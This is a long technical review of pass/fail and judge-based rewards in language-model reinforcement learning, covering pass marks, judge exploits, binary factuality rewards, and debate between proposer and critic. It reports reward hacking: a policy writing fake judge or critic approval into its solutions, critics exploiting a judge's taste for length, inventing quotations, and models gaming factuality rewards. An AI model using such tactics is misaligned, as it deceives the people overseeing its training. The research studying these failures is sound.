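Quality improves at first and then collapses, while the average score keeps rising. The best pass mark depends on how common scoring errors are among the very highest scores, where an ordinary audit gives the least information. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar theoretical result, that a judge's behaviour near a false-accept rate of zero limits the accuracy the policy can reach, and that measurements made with little compute cannot predict this limit.

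### No credit above, no guidance below

Raising the mark has another drawback, because a gate doesn't distinguish between drafts far below it. In the running example, the drafts that scored 5 and 2 get the same failing result. The gate also treats all passing drafts the same, including those that scored 7 and 9, so a policy that already writes adequate reports gets no extra reward for writing excellent ones.

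A pass mark on a total score also lets easy criteria make up for hard ones. If a report needs to meet seven of ten criteria, the policy can pass without checking its sources, addressing counter-evidence or stating its uncertainty. The developer can prevent this by requiring every criterion, but then passes become rare. If each draft has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of six criteria, one draft in 64 passes on average, and all eight drafts in a group fail 88% of the time.

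*SEVA* (2026), a paper on training a model to check facts, reports this problem with a pass/fail reward on outputs that have several required parts. Its reward gives 0.63 to an answer with good reasoning but a wrong label, while a check of the label alone gives the same answer zero. *SEVA* argues that the learning signal vanishes when most rewards are zero. As shown earlier, that holds only for groups in which every output fails, because a single passing output in a group of eight gets a large advantage.

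### Changes that no verdict shows

A policy's scores can also change without changing any verdict. With a mark of 7, suppose every score moves away from the mark by half its distance. A 9 becomes a 10, a 6 becomes a 5.5 and a 5 becomes a 4, yet the same outputs pass. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, calls this a stretch. With mark $\tau$ and stretch factor $d > 0$, the new score is

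$$s' = \tau + d\,(s-\tau).$$

Adding a third grade can reveal a drop in score that pass/fail would miss. If "partly met" covers scores from 4.5 up to 7, the output that fell from 5 to 4 moves from "partly met" to "not met".

Cole proves a more general result for scores that follow a joint normal distribution across several criteria. If one criterion's scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share that passes determines only the ratio $(\tau-\mu)/\sigma$. A stretch multiplies $\tau-\mu$ and $\sigma$ by the same number, so the ratio stays the same. The correlations between criteria also stay the same, so even the full pattern of verdicts cannot be used to detect the stretch. Adding a second threshold $\tau_2$ also gives $(\tau_2-\mu)/\sigma$. The two ratios differ by $(\tau_2-\tau)/\sigma$, and since both thresholds are known, this difference determines $\sigma$ and then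 $\mu$. Two thresholds give three grades, so three grades are enough to rule out every stretch except $d=1$.

To check the theorem on a real judge, Cole fitted this model to scores on seven criteria for math problems and seven for college-level science problems, then stretched one criterion at a time. None of the 14 constructed cases could be detected from the pass/fail verdicts. With a stretch of 1.5 and three grades, a statistical test on 1,024 outputs detected each of them at least 96.5% of the time. The test used the exact form of both distributions, which a developer would not have.

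The results for open-ended work are weaker. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions, Cole's model of ordinary improvement predicted changes in the grades less accurately than assuming no change. Cole suggests that varied clinical tasks may improve on separate criteria instead of on all of them together. Essays probably vary in the same way.

A second problem is that some changes look exactly like real improvement, however many grades there are. This happens when a change raises the score on each criterion in proportion to how strongly that criterion reflects overall quality. A flattering style that makes an essay seem better on every criterion could do this. Cole constructed two sets of scores with identical grades but an implied difference of 18 percentage points in accuracy, and one could distinguish them only by using evidence from outside the judge.

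Ordinary training did not produce an exactly invisible exploit. Cole trained ten runs with a reward that favoured presentation and penalised soundness, and all ten changed the verdicts in ways that the model of ordinary improvement could not explain. Four searches for an exactly invisible exploit also found none, though they covered limited pools of outputs. A stretch changes no verdict, so it earns the policy no extra pass/fail reward. The practical risk is that good outputs drift down towards the pass mark unnoticed.

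Cole recommends keeping at least three grades. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses yes/no labels for each criterion, because people disagree about where one grade ends and the next begins. It removes the 13.8% of labels marked "partially", since the word could mean anything from 10% to 90%. This disagreement also matters for Cole's theorem, which requires fixed thresholds, and in Cole's own runs they moved by more than sampling noise explains. A middle grade is most useful when the judge has a precise definition of it, such as "names a source but gives no page".

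### Which flaws does a policy find first?

A judge may have many flaws that a policy never discovers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) propose a way to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. They multiply how often the starting policy produces a given kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it, and call the product the exposure. A kind of bad answer that makes up 4% of outputs and is accepted 30% of the time has a higher exposure than one that makes up 1% of outputs and is accepted 90% of the time.

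Lyu and colleagues tested the idea with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, using seven judges and 14 known kinds of degenerate answer. The starting model wrote such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so they added examples to its fine-tuning data in controlled amounts before training it with GRPO. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first kind of degenerate answer it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-accept rate in only 6. In six further runs with only two kinds added, at 3% to 3.8% of the data, the model always exploited the one with the higher exposure first.

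The judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers and another 93.3%, but on hard problems the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to these problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones. Since GRPO gives rarer passes a larger advantage, an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have on an easy problem. GRPO also discourages exploits that pass less often than the policy's average answer.

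These effects depend on the share of outputs that pass, so raising the pass mark should produce them too. If a higher mark cuts the pass rate for ordinary drafts from 60% to 10%, a trick that passes 40% of the time goes from below average to far above it. Lyu and colleagues varied the problems, not the pass mark, so this prediction needs testing.

For essays, a developer could sample the starting policy, look for suspicious habits such as unsupported citations, and measure how often the judge accepts essays with each habit. This covers only flaws the developer thinks to look for. It also doesn't reveal flaws that emerge later in training, and in several runs another flaw replaced the first.

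### Rewarding only answers with no error found

Pass/fail rewards have worked well for factual accuracy. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) introduced Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). For each response, a program retrieves relevant passages from saved web pages, and a verifier model compares the whole response with them. The response gets a reward of 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

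They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on real user prompts and compared this reward with two graded ones. One, VeriScore, splits a response into claims and rewards the share that retrieved passages support. The other is a judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The table shows results for the eight-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers on general requests, after adjusting for length.

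| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Quality rating, 0–10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On long answers, Binary RAR reduced false claims only slightly more than VeriScore did. They differed more in usefulness, with Binary RAR lowering the model's AlpacaEval score by 0.8 points, compared with 12.5 for VeriScore. Training on the quality rating made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised that rating by only 0.1, because the judge gave more weight to detail.

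VeriScore can reward worse writing because it gives partial credit. A biography with six true claims out of ten gets a reward of 0.6. Adding ten trivial but true claims raises the reward to 16/20, or 0.8, without fixing any of the four errors. Replacing the whole biography with a few vague truths raises it to 1. Under Binary RAR, padding earns nothing while a detected error remains. Vague truths still get full reward, but so does a detailed answer with no errors. Chen and colleagues found that, in practice, VeriScore encouraged both irrelevant facts and broad, trivially true statements.

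Some of their additional tests show that making a reward binary doesn't by itself prevent gaming. When they gave 1 to any response with a VeriScore above 0.5 and 0 to the rest, usefulness still fell. Padding can defeat that rule too, since adding three trivial truths to a response with four true claims out of ten raises its share of true claims from 0.4 to 0.54. In another test, the same verifier gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a binary verdict, and the policy exploited the verifier's tendency to rate certain styles higher. That test offers the closest comparison of graded and binary rewards, although the question also changed, from whether the response contains an error to how confident the verifier is that it doesn't.

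The main comparison between Binary RAR and VeriScore varies more than the form of the reward. VeriScore requires support for each claim, while Binary RAR requires only that nothing contradicts the response, so an invented detail can pass if it is too obscure to appear in the retrieved pages. The final evaluation of long answers checks for support and would penalize such details, so the improvement there did not come from hiding errors in them. Training with VeriScore also stopped after 1,000 steps to limit damage to general abilities, while the other runs usually lasted 2,000.

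Graded factuality rewards can also include protections. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a version of the VeriScore reward with added terms for detail and relevance, which discourage very short answers. In *FAITH* (2026), a finer reward raised precision on question answering by 1.52 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for a binary reward. Published gains in this area need independent checks. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) retrained a model with a different factuality reward, FactGRPO, and the model's average reward rose by only 0.014 over 400 steps.

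### Can the model pass by saying less?

Binary RAR gives models a stronger incentive than VeriScore does to make fewer claims. If each claim has a 90% chance of being right, the expected share of true claims is 90% at any length, but the chance of no errors falls from 59% with five claims to 12% with 20. In the extreme case, a model can always pass by answering "I don't know".

The trained model said less, mostly by dropping false claims. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, the model learned to abstain. The values in the table are calculated from the error rates and the accuracy on attempted questions that Chen and colleagues report for PopQA, a set of factual questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

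| | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

On PopQA, the model's correct answers fell by 2.4 points, while its wrong answers fell by 44.4 points. If it had abstained just as often but at random, its correct answers would have fallen to about 10%. When it was instructed to answer every question, it was as accurate as before, so it had not lost the knowledge.

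The KL penalty helps explain why abstention was selective. As an earlier section showed, an ideal policy trained on pass/fail verdicts keeps the starting model's relative probabilities for the outputs that pass. If the starting model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, wrongly 38% and abstains 2%, removing the wrong answers leaves 97% correct and 3% abstentions. If it starts with 1% correct, 95% wrong and 4% abstentions, it ends up abstaining 80% of the time.

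The protection fails if the penalty is too weak. In one test with a penalty of 0.001, the model gamed Binary RAR by giving very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. With a penalty of 0.003, its answers stayed informative. The main run of the eight-billion-parameter model also used 0.001, but its score didn't fall, so the safe setting probably depends on the model.

*KARL* (2026) found that rewards for abstaining can drive a model to abstain on every question. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so GRPO reinforces the abstentions before the model has found correct answers. Once every output is an abstention, the rewards are all equal, so learning stops.

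*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reduces the reward for abstaining on questions that the model can probably answer. In its simplest form, the reward for abstaining is $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's estimated chance of being right. At $p = 0.8$, abstaining earns 0.2 and answering earns 0.8 on average, so the model should answer. At $p = 0.1$, it should abstain. This reward is no longer pass/fail, because the amount earned for abstaining varies with $p$.

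Binary RAR would be harder to satisfy with long research reports than with biographies. If each of 100 claims has a 99% chance of passing the check, 37% of reports pass. At 95% per claim, only 0.6% pass, and 95% of eight-draft groups contain no passing draft. In the few groups that do, the rewarded draft would tend to be the one with the fewest claims.

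## Does debate make a better gate?

The policy trains on whatever the gate accepts, so debate helps a gate most when the critic exposes flaws that the judge would have missed. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 outputs are good and that the judge accepts 90 of the good ones. If it also accepts 20% of the bad outputs, 180 get in, and only 33% of the accepted set is good. If a critic's objections cut the false-accept rate to 12%, 108 bad outputs get in and the good share rises to 45%, even though the judge accepts no more good outputs than before.

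### Five pairings of debater and judge

Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic changes a judge's verdicts. In each pairing, a stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model decided whether the proposer's answer was correct. They used about 980 competitive programming problems with hidden tests and about 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. They mainly compared this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

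The percentages in the table are approximate, because they are calculated from the error counts that Elasky and colleagues report.

| Debater / judge | Task | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, debate | Accepted answers that are right, consultancy | Accepted answers that are right, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 61% | 33% | 81% | 89% |
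| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | 49% | 22% | 77% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | ARC | 70% | 47% | 68% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 42% | 42% | 82% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 38% | 43% | 80% | 79% |

Debate improved the accepted set on three pairings and made almost no difference on the other two. Elasky and colleagues report that false accepts fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points as a share of all answers on the three that improved. Most of the answers were right, so the drop is larger as a share of wrong answers, at 23 to 28 points. The true-accept rate changed by less than three points.

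Even after debate, these judges accepted between a fifth and a half of wrong answers. At the Gemini rates, if only one output in ten were good, debate would raise the share of accepted outputs that are good from 18% to 33%. The rates would probably differ on tasks that the policy fails that often.

A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post about the same project, objected to macro-F1, the group's main measure for scoring judges. F1 combines precision and recall for one class, and macro-F1 averages it over right and wrong answers, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly even when most answers are right. The commenter pointed out that macro-F1 can also favour a judge merely for accepting and rejecting in more equal numbers, which debate judges tend to do.

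Elasky and colleagues answered the objection with a calculation for the larger Qwen pairing. Judges that guessed at random, but accepted answers as often as the real ones did, would score 0.498 under debate and 0.487 under consultancy. The real difference was 0.14, so acceptance rates explain little of it. They also measured Youden's J, the true-accept rate minus the false-accept rate. This quantity determines whether training on noisy verdicts helps or harms the policy. On the three successful pairings, debate raised it by 26 to 29 points.

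### What one critique adds

Consultancy is a weak baseline for a gate, because a developer who doesn't want a debate can just have the judge read the answer. The post compares debate with this option and adds three pairings on competition mathematics. The table shows macro-F1.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer alone | Answer and one critique | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
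| ARC | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| ARC | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
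| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

*When does debate help a weak judge* reports gains over consultancy on five of the eight pairings. I count gains over reading the answer alone on four. The exception is the gpt-oss judge on mathematics, where the proposer's one-sided defence in consultancy lowered the judge's score from 0.750 to 0.682 and debate lowered it by less.

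The critic's opening statement accounts for nearly all of the benefit. On the three successful pairings in the original experiment, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. On the larger Qwen pairing, having the judge read a stored answer cost about 1.6 cents per problem. Adding one critique raised the cost to 2.1 cents, and a full debate cost 5.9 cents.

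On the Opus pairing, one critique helped in a different way, by making Opus 4.5 reject fewer correct grids. It rejected about a third of them when it judged the answer alone and almost none when it also had a critique. It also accepted more of the wrong grids, about 49% instead of 41%. The odds that an accepted answer was right still improved by a factor of about 1.25, but the critique made the gate more lenient, which would be a problem for a developer who had added a critic to make it stricter.

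A better judge can replace much of what the critic adds. When Elasky and colleagues swapped the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge for the 122-billion-parameter model, the judge's score on the answer alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801, while the score with one critique stayed at 0.85. The judge's prompt also affects how much debate helps. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to build its own checks. With a simpler prompt, the smaller judge did better under consultancy and no worse under debate, which cut debate's advantage over consultancy from 14 points to 7.3. The group considers 7.3 the more reliable estimate for this pairing.

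### Does the judge check the critique?

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

One programming problem requires a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The proposer's program reported the task as impossible only when $s$ was less than $n$, although the smallest achievable sum is $2n-1$. Without a critic, the Qwen judge traced the sample inputs, found no error and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, an input not in the problem statement, and found that the program built a tree with a sum of 5.

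The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. The critic had found that a program gave the wrong output for $n=0$. The judge drew up a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for $n=0$, though the actual program had none, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Claude Opus reviewed samples of the transcripts for this kind of checking. In the three successful pairings, the judges did their own work in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they reached after a critique. For gpt-oss, the figure fell from 67% to 82% without a critic to between 16% and 31% with one, so the critique seems to have replaced the judge's own work. No human checked these labels, but a difference that large is unlikely to be an artefact of the reviewer.

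The evidence for the two conditions is weaker than the examples suggest. Both held on three pairings and both failed on two, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, which might explain the result without either condition. A judge that writes out a check may still be following the critic, and on the successful pairings the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's. The larger Qwen judge's recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions may explain some of that drop, but *When does debate help a weak judge* concedes that the judge is probably often "just rubber stamping".

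If so, the accepted set is close to what the critic would have accepted by itself, and the developer could use the critic as the gate. The argument for keeping a separate judge is that a stronger critic may not be trustworthy. These experiments do not test that case, because the critic was not trained to win and was free to agree with the proposer. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also called the design a scaffolded grader rather than an adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it is not adversarial.

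The flaws that still get through matter most over repeated rounds because, as an earlier section showed, repeating the gate removes random errors but keeps bad outputs that the judge accepts every time. When a critic wrongly endorsed an answer, it had usually adopted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer only within that frame. Proposer, critic and judge came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may share blind spots. A critic from another family might catch more of the flaws they miss, and the group planned to test that.

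Ambiguous tasks are another problem. In an earlier experiment by the same group on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the measured false-accept rate was 90% with debate and 30% when the judge read the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced the increase to unclear task descriptions and faulty tests, and an automated review later flagged 57% of the 1,140 tasks. Some of the "false accepts" were valid programs that the tests wrongly failed. An essay prompt usually allows several readings, so a critic can win by insisting on one the writer did not choose. A rubric that specifies the intended reading in advance would make this harder.

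### Selecting solutions that survive a critique

The experiments above measure verdict quality. Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n as a substitute for debate training and measured the quality of the outputs that the verdicts select, which is closer to what a gate passes on to training.

For each question, the proposer wrote 50 solutions, and a critic wrote 50 critiques of each. In some runs, the proposer also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. Those runs produced over 50,000 texts per question, which cost about $500. Unlike the critic in the experiments above, this one was told to attack every solution and never concede.

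Selection works backwards through the debate. For each solution, the critic's side picks the critique that lowers the judge's score most from a sample of $m$. The solution's value is the expected score after that choice, and the proposer's side picks the solution with the highest value from a sample of $n$. Setting $m=1$ leaves the critic unoptimised. The final measurement is how often the selected solution is correct.

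In an invented example, a judge without a critic scores a correct solution 0.7 and a wrong one 0.8, so it would select the wrong one. With each of three different critiques, the correct solution scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the wrong one scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The averages are 0.60 and 0.53, so averaging over the critiques already puts the correct solution first. Using only the most damaging critique of each solution gives 0.5 and 0.1, which widens the gap but selects the same solution.

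Each score is the judge's probability of answering with a one-word "yes". These scores avoid the ties that a few pass/fail votes would produce. If the judge passed each of the 50 solutions on 90% of readings, for example, about 30 would tie at five votes out of five. A gate can work with such coarse votes because it only has to separate acceptable outputs from the rest.

In the main runs, the debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning turned off, and the judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs). Arcadia Alignment kept only questions that Sonnet had solved in one to four of eight attempts, so that selection could improve the results.

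On LiveCodeBench, using the judge alone to pick the best of 20 solutions raised the judge's score, but the chosen solutions were correct less often than single samples. On ARC, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points, so selecting with a weak judge does not always lower accuracy.

Adding a critic removed the over-fitting on LiveCodeBench. The judge's scores fell and the selected solutions were more often correct. The same happened on the Lean proofs. Rebuttals improved results further on LiveCodeBench and ARC, but on Lean they raised the judge's scores and lowered accuracy. This is possibly because the judge could not run the proofs and had to trust the proposer's account of what each step does.

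Debate also gives the system more text to work with, so Arcadia Alignment let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debate contained. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC, but the extra thinking did better on Lean. The broad pattern also held on 30 questions drawn at random from those Sonnet solved sometimes but not always.

A developer who adds an adversarial critic to a gate has to set the pass mark again. If the critic lowers every score by the same amount, best-of-n still picks the same outputs, but a gate with a pass mark of 0.7 might reject nearly everything, including most of the good outputs.

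### Does a harsher critic help?

Picking the most damaging critique made no measurable difference to accuracy on average, but Arcadia Alignment does not conclude that optimising the critic is useless. Stronger selection means that fewer critiques determine the result, so the estimates become noisier where an effect would be largest. The questions may also have been too easy, since one ordinary critique already raised accuracy close to its maximum on some of them.

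The average hides differences between questions. Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, because the stronger critiques contained a numerical counterexample. It hurt on one question, because even the strongest critiques contained no counterexample.

One of the successful critiques correctly rejected a formula but gave a wrong number as evidence. The question asks how many steps a random walk needs on average to visit every node of a star-shaped tree, and the proposer had guessed a formula from a single sample. After a weak critique that found no counterexample, the judge gave the solution 0.59. A stronger critique considered two branches of length one, for which the formula gives 6. The critic claimed that the true answer was 4, and the judge gave the solution zero. The true answer is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the first leaf and then makes two-step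 trips through the centre, each with a one-in-two chance of ending at the other leaf, which adds four steps on average. Since the judge accepted the wrong number, a made-up one could presumably have led it to reject a correct solution.

A judge limited to one word cannot check such arithmetic step by step. Arcadia Alignment repeated the LiveCodeBench experiment with a judge that reasoned before answering, and averaged eight verdicts per transcript. Accuracy rose when the judge worked alone, but the other results hardly changed.

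According to a follow-up comment under the post, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques improved selection a lot. Using the same critiques to find the harshest one added almost nothing, except on LiveCodeBench when rebuttals were included. For a gate, this suggests sampling several critiques of each output and applying the pass mark to the average score, which also depends less on any single fabricated objection.

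### What selection cannot show about training

Arcadia Alignment considers success under best-of-n necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning to work with the same debate protocol. Best-of-n treats each question separately, so it cannot show whether a model would learn one trick that fools the judge on every question. Training can also amplify behaviour so rare in the original model that best-of-20 would be unlikely to sample it. The judge answered in one word and the debaters had no private reasoning, whereas a realistic training run would probably allow the judge longer answers and let the debaters reason privately. The group also did not test how far the results depend on its debate prompts, and it warns against drawing broad conclusions from so few questions.

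Some of these limits matter less for a gate than for reinforcement learning. In the first round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the selected solutions are the training data, so their accuracy directly measures the quality of what the policy would imitate. Uncertainty begins in the second round, because the proposer has by then learned from solutions that survived the critic. It grows if the critic also learns from the verdicts, as when Kenton and colleagues used the debate's outcome as the reward.

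Neither group tested essays or reports. The most effective critiques in these experiments gave the judge something small to check, such as one input or one cell of a grid. The nearest equivalents in a report are a citation that doesn't support its claim or two passages that contradict each other. A critic could quote the claim and its source, or the two passages, for the judge to compare. An objection that the argument is shallow or leaves out an important consideration gives the judge much less to check, so the verdict is likely to depend more on how persuasive the critic is.

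## What happens when the debate outcome is itself the reward?

In the gate experiments, the verdicts only selected outputs, and neither the proposer nor the critic learned from them. Kenton and colleagues trained both on the verdicts. Debate reduced reward hacking and raised accuracy a little, but the critic learned to exploit the judge until the researchers limited the length of its critiques.

### How votes become rewards

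One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both the proposer and the critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights never change. The proposer writes a solution to a math problem, the critic writes a short critique of it, and the judge then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The proposer's reward is its share of the votes, $r$, and the critic's reward is $1-r$.

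The two rewards always sum to one, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting one half from each would make it zero-sum, as in Irving and colleagues' proposal, without changing either side's best strategy.

In about half of the debates, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, each with its own critique, and the group of solutions is used to train the proposer. In the rest, it writes one solution and several critiques of it, and the group of critiques is used to train the critic. Both kinds of training update the same weights.

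These rewards do little to encourage fair criticism. If the critic confirms that a correct solution is right, all eight votes will probably go to the proposer, and the critic gets 0. An unfounded objection that wins two votes earns 0.25. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. Although its default prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" and included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, it ended up behaving like a critic prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solution. The design relies on the judge to recognize false objections, so that finding a real error earns more than inventing one.

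### Accuracy and the judge's reliability

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other rewards. One was the same judge's votes without a critic, and the other was a check of the final answer against the true one. The table shows the highest accuracy on validation problems with each reward.

| Reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
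| Debate | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true answers. The paper reports a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than that of the judge alone. By its own account, this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent, when they tend to succeed or fail together because some problems are harder than others. The 45% estimate depends on a single run with true answers.

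Finding the point of peak accuracy also requires true answers, which a developer training on essays would not have. Kenton and colleagues therefore give more weight to what happened after the peak. With the judge alone, accuracy fell as training continued, even though the reward kept rising, whereas accuracy stayed near its peak with debate.

They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If $t$ and $f$ are the true-accept and false-accept rates, $p$ is the share of solutions that are right and $q$ is the share that the judge accepts, then

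$$\mathrm{MCC} = (t-f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

The MCC is closely related to the gap in average advantage between good and bad outputs under GRPO, which is $(t-f)/\sigma$, as given in an earlier section. With one pass/fail vote per solution, $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the gap is the MCC divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At a given accuracy, a lower MCC means training favours correct solutions less strongly.

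Suppose 70% of solutions are right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.53 and the average reward is 0.82. If the policy then learns a style for which the judge accepts 99% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones, the average reward rises to 0.96 while the MCC falls to 0.22. The judge-only runs followed this pattern, but under debate the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

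Without a critic, the model learned to add fake approval to its solutions, written as if it came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. During training, the judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a secretary receives nine letters in order during the day and always types the one on top of the pile. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The model assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, so it counted only the sets of earlier letters that might remain and got $2^7 = 128$. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possible orders, which gives a total of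 704. The model also wrote in its solution that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge had praised its logic. The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted the answer.

When training included a critic, these remarks did not develop, although the proposer still took unjustified shortcuts. The critic learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority, so averaging the votes rewarded the critic for objections that a majority verdict would not have rewarded.

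### Was debate only slower?

Debate took more training steps than the judge-only runs to reach its peak. Only half of each batch trained the proposer, and Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-sided training stable. So at any step, the proposer had received much less training than in the judge-only runs, and that alone might delay reward hacking.

Two findings suggest this isn't the whole explanation. A slower version of the same process should reach the same peak later, but debate's peak was higher. The researchers also played earlier and later versions of each side against one another. The critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and the proposer about 40%, so the stable accuracy afterwards was probably a plateau. A judge-only run at the lower learning rate would test this more directly.

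### The critic can exploit the judge too

In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to this unless something restrains the players. Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented it. At 150 words, the critiques became more aggressive, with bold type and emphatic language, and the critic sometimes dominated, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

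A good objection can fit within such a limit. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the proposer's answer required a cubic equation to have three positive roots. The critic pointed out that the equation had only one real root at the proposer's chosen value, and the judge rejected the solution. Other errors take longer to explain, so a limit that prevents exploitation may also exclude some useful critiques.

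To test a weaker judge, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy exploited this judge quickly. Adding a critique improved accuracy and the judge's reliability, and letting the proposer reply to the critique improved both further. With the reply, the weak judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge did with a critique alone. The standard judge gained nothing from the reply in preliminary runs.

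The debates before the weak judge were often dishonest, though the solutions still improved. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, while the proposer's replies used capital letters and accusations. A developer who will deploy only the proposer may accept this dishonesty, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the trained critic as a reviewer.

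### How can training work when nearly every solution loses?

A proposer can still learn when the critic wins too often. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier math problems, which used Qwen3-30B-A3B for both debaters and a much smaller model as the judge. Accuracy rose during training and ended higher than without a critic. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer version of the debate, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

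Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why the experiment limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The main results also come from a single random seed. Even so, they show that a proposer can improve while the judge becomes less reliable.

This can happen because group-relative training depends on which solutions lose least. Suppose eight solutions to one problem receive these vote shares after harsh critiques:

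| Votes for the solution | Reward | GRPO advantage | Majority gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | +2.12 | Reject |
| 1 of 8 (two solutions) | 0.125 | +0.71 | Reject |
| 0 of 8 (five solutions) | 0 | −0.71 | Reject |

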